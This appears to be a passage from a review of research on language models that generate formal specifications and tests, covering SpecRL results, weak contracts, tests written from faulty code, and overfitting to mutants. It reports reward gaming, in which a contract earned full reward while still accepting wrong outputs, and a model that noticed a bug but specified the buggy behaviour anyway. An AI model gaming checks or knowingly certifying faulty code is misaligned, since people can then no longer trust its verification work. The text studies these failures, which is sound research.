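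To build the test sets, a language model proposes inputs, the program is run to get the correct outputs, and the language model changes those outputs into plausible wrong ones. Doing this for 5,002 programs produced 58,256 wrong outputs and cost about $250.

Huang and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models, which already had some training on Dafny, on 4,389 programs translated from Python. They tested them on 232 longer programs from programming contests. For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, these are the results of a single attempt:

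| Training | Verified | Wrong outputs rejected | Provably at least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.4% | 18.2% | 2.9% |
| Fixed bonus for matching the reference's strength | 7.8% | 17.6% | 3.0% |
| SpecRL | 10.4% | 24.3% | 5.9% |

The fixed bonus stops being useful when the reference is weak. For example, the method `findItem` reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. Its reference requires a matching item to exist if the answer is true, but doesn't restrict false answers. A program that always returns false therefore satisfies it, and it rejects only 2 of the 8 wrong outputs. The model trained with the bonus wrote a contract that also handled a match in the first position. That was enough for full reward, but the contract rejects only 5 of the wrong outputs. The SpecRL model's contract requires the answer to be true exactly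 when a match exists, which rejects all 8.

SpecRL also nearly doubled the share of programs that verified. Huang and colleagues attribute the increase to programs with several methods, where a weak contract on one method can block the proof of another. About nine in ten attempts still failed. GPT-5.1, a much larger model from 2025 without this training, verified 11.1% of the programs and rejected 19.6% of the wrong outputs.

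The rejection rates are harder to interpret because they apparently include contracts that Dafny did not verify. If 24.3% is an average over all attempts, the 10.4% of attempts that verified can account for less than half of it. The rest would come from contracts that failed verification, and a false contract may reject wrong outputs only because it rejects nearly every output.

When Huang and colleagues removed the reward for verification in an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rejection rate rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but fewer contracts verified than before reinforcement learning. When they removed the reward for strength instead, the rejection rate fell to 19.1%, still above the 17.8% measured before reinforcement learning. Rewarding verification without strength therefore slowed the improvement in this experiment but did not make contracts weaker on average. The rule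 against trivial contracts may have prevented a worse result.

### Feedback from a faulty program

All three systems take the right outputs from a program they assume is correct. Suppose `Max` had a bug that made it skip the last number. On `[3,1,4,1,5]` it would return 4, and a tool that creates wrong outputs by adding 1 would list 5, the correct answer, as an output that the contract must reject. The feedback would then steer the model towards a contract that enforces the bug.

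In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted small faults in 145 code changes from three Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept the faults that the projects' own tests missed but that some test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote ordinary tests from the faulty code, with up to six turns to make each test pass.

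| Project | Tests that enforced the fault | Tests that revealed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 16.9% | 2.6% |
| Qiskit | 8.4% | 2.4% |
| pandas | 16.9% | 4.8% |

The remaining tests did not distinguish the faulty code from the correct code. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, and the generated test required the default call to raise an error. A tool that keeps only passing tests would keep this one and discard every test that revealed a fault. The study examined tests, not specifications, but a system that learns the correct outputs by running the code has the same weakness.

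A model can identify a bug in the code and still write a specification that describes the buggy behaviour. In *Seeking Specifications*, Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025) planted bugs in 50 small C programs and asked DeepSeek-R1 for contracts three times per program. With the original function names, the model identified the bug in 110 of 150 attempts. But it wrote in its reasoning that it would describe the code as given. One palindrome checker, for example, compared the first character with the end-of-string marker. The model identified this mistake but still wrote a contract for the faulty behaviour.

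When Granberry and colleagues told the model that the code might contain bugs and asked it to specify what the code was meant to do, its contracts matched the intended behaviour more closely. The researchers did not measure how often this worked, and most of the programs were well-known algorithms whose purpose a model can recognise from the code. For something like a company's own pricing rule, a person or a document would have to supply the intent.

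If a task has several right answers, SpecRL's method can reward the model for excluding one of them, even when the program it relies on is correct. For example, if a program for `min_sublist` returns [4] where [3] would be equally right, the method can list [3] as a wrong output.

### Fitting the mutants

A model that learns from a fixed set of mutants could learn to reject those and little else. There is some evidence against the simplest form of this problem, since the agents in *Spec-Harness* improved on inputs they had not seen and SpecRL's gains carried over to new programs. More of SpecRL's contracts were also provably as strong as the reference, a measure that doesn't use the wrong outputs. Le and colleagues describe no separate set of mutants for SpecMind's final scores on EvalPlus, so those scores don't provide similar evidence.

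New inputs do not help if the tool always alters the outputs in the same way. For example, a contract for the largest number in an array might require only that the result is an element of the array. For `[10,50,20]`, the right output is 50, and Spec-Harness's alterations for integers would give 48, 49, 51, 52 and 0. The contract rejects all five and gets a perfect score on this input, even though it would also accept the wrong output 10. SpecRL's test set for `Max` does include an element that is not the largest, because a language model chose the wrong outputs to expose likely omissions. The test set therefore catches this omission, but it can miss others that the model's chosen outputs do not cover.
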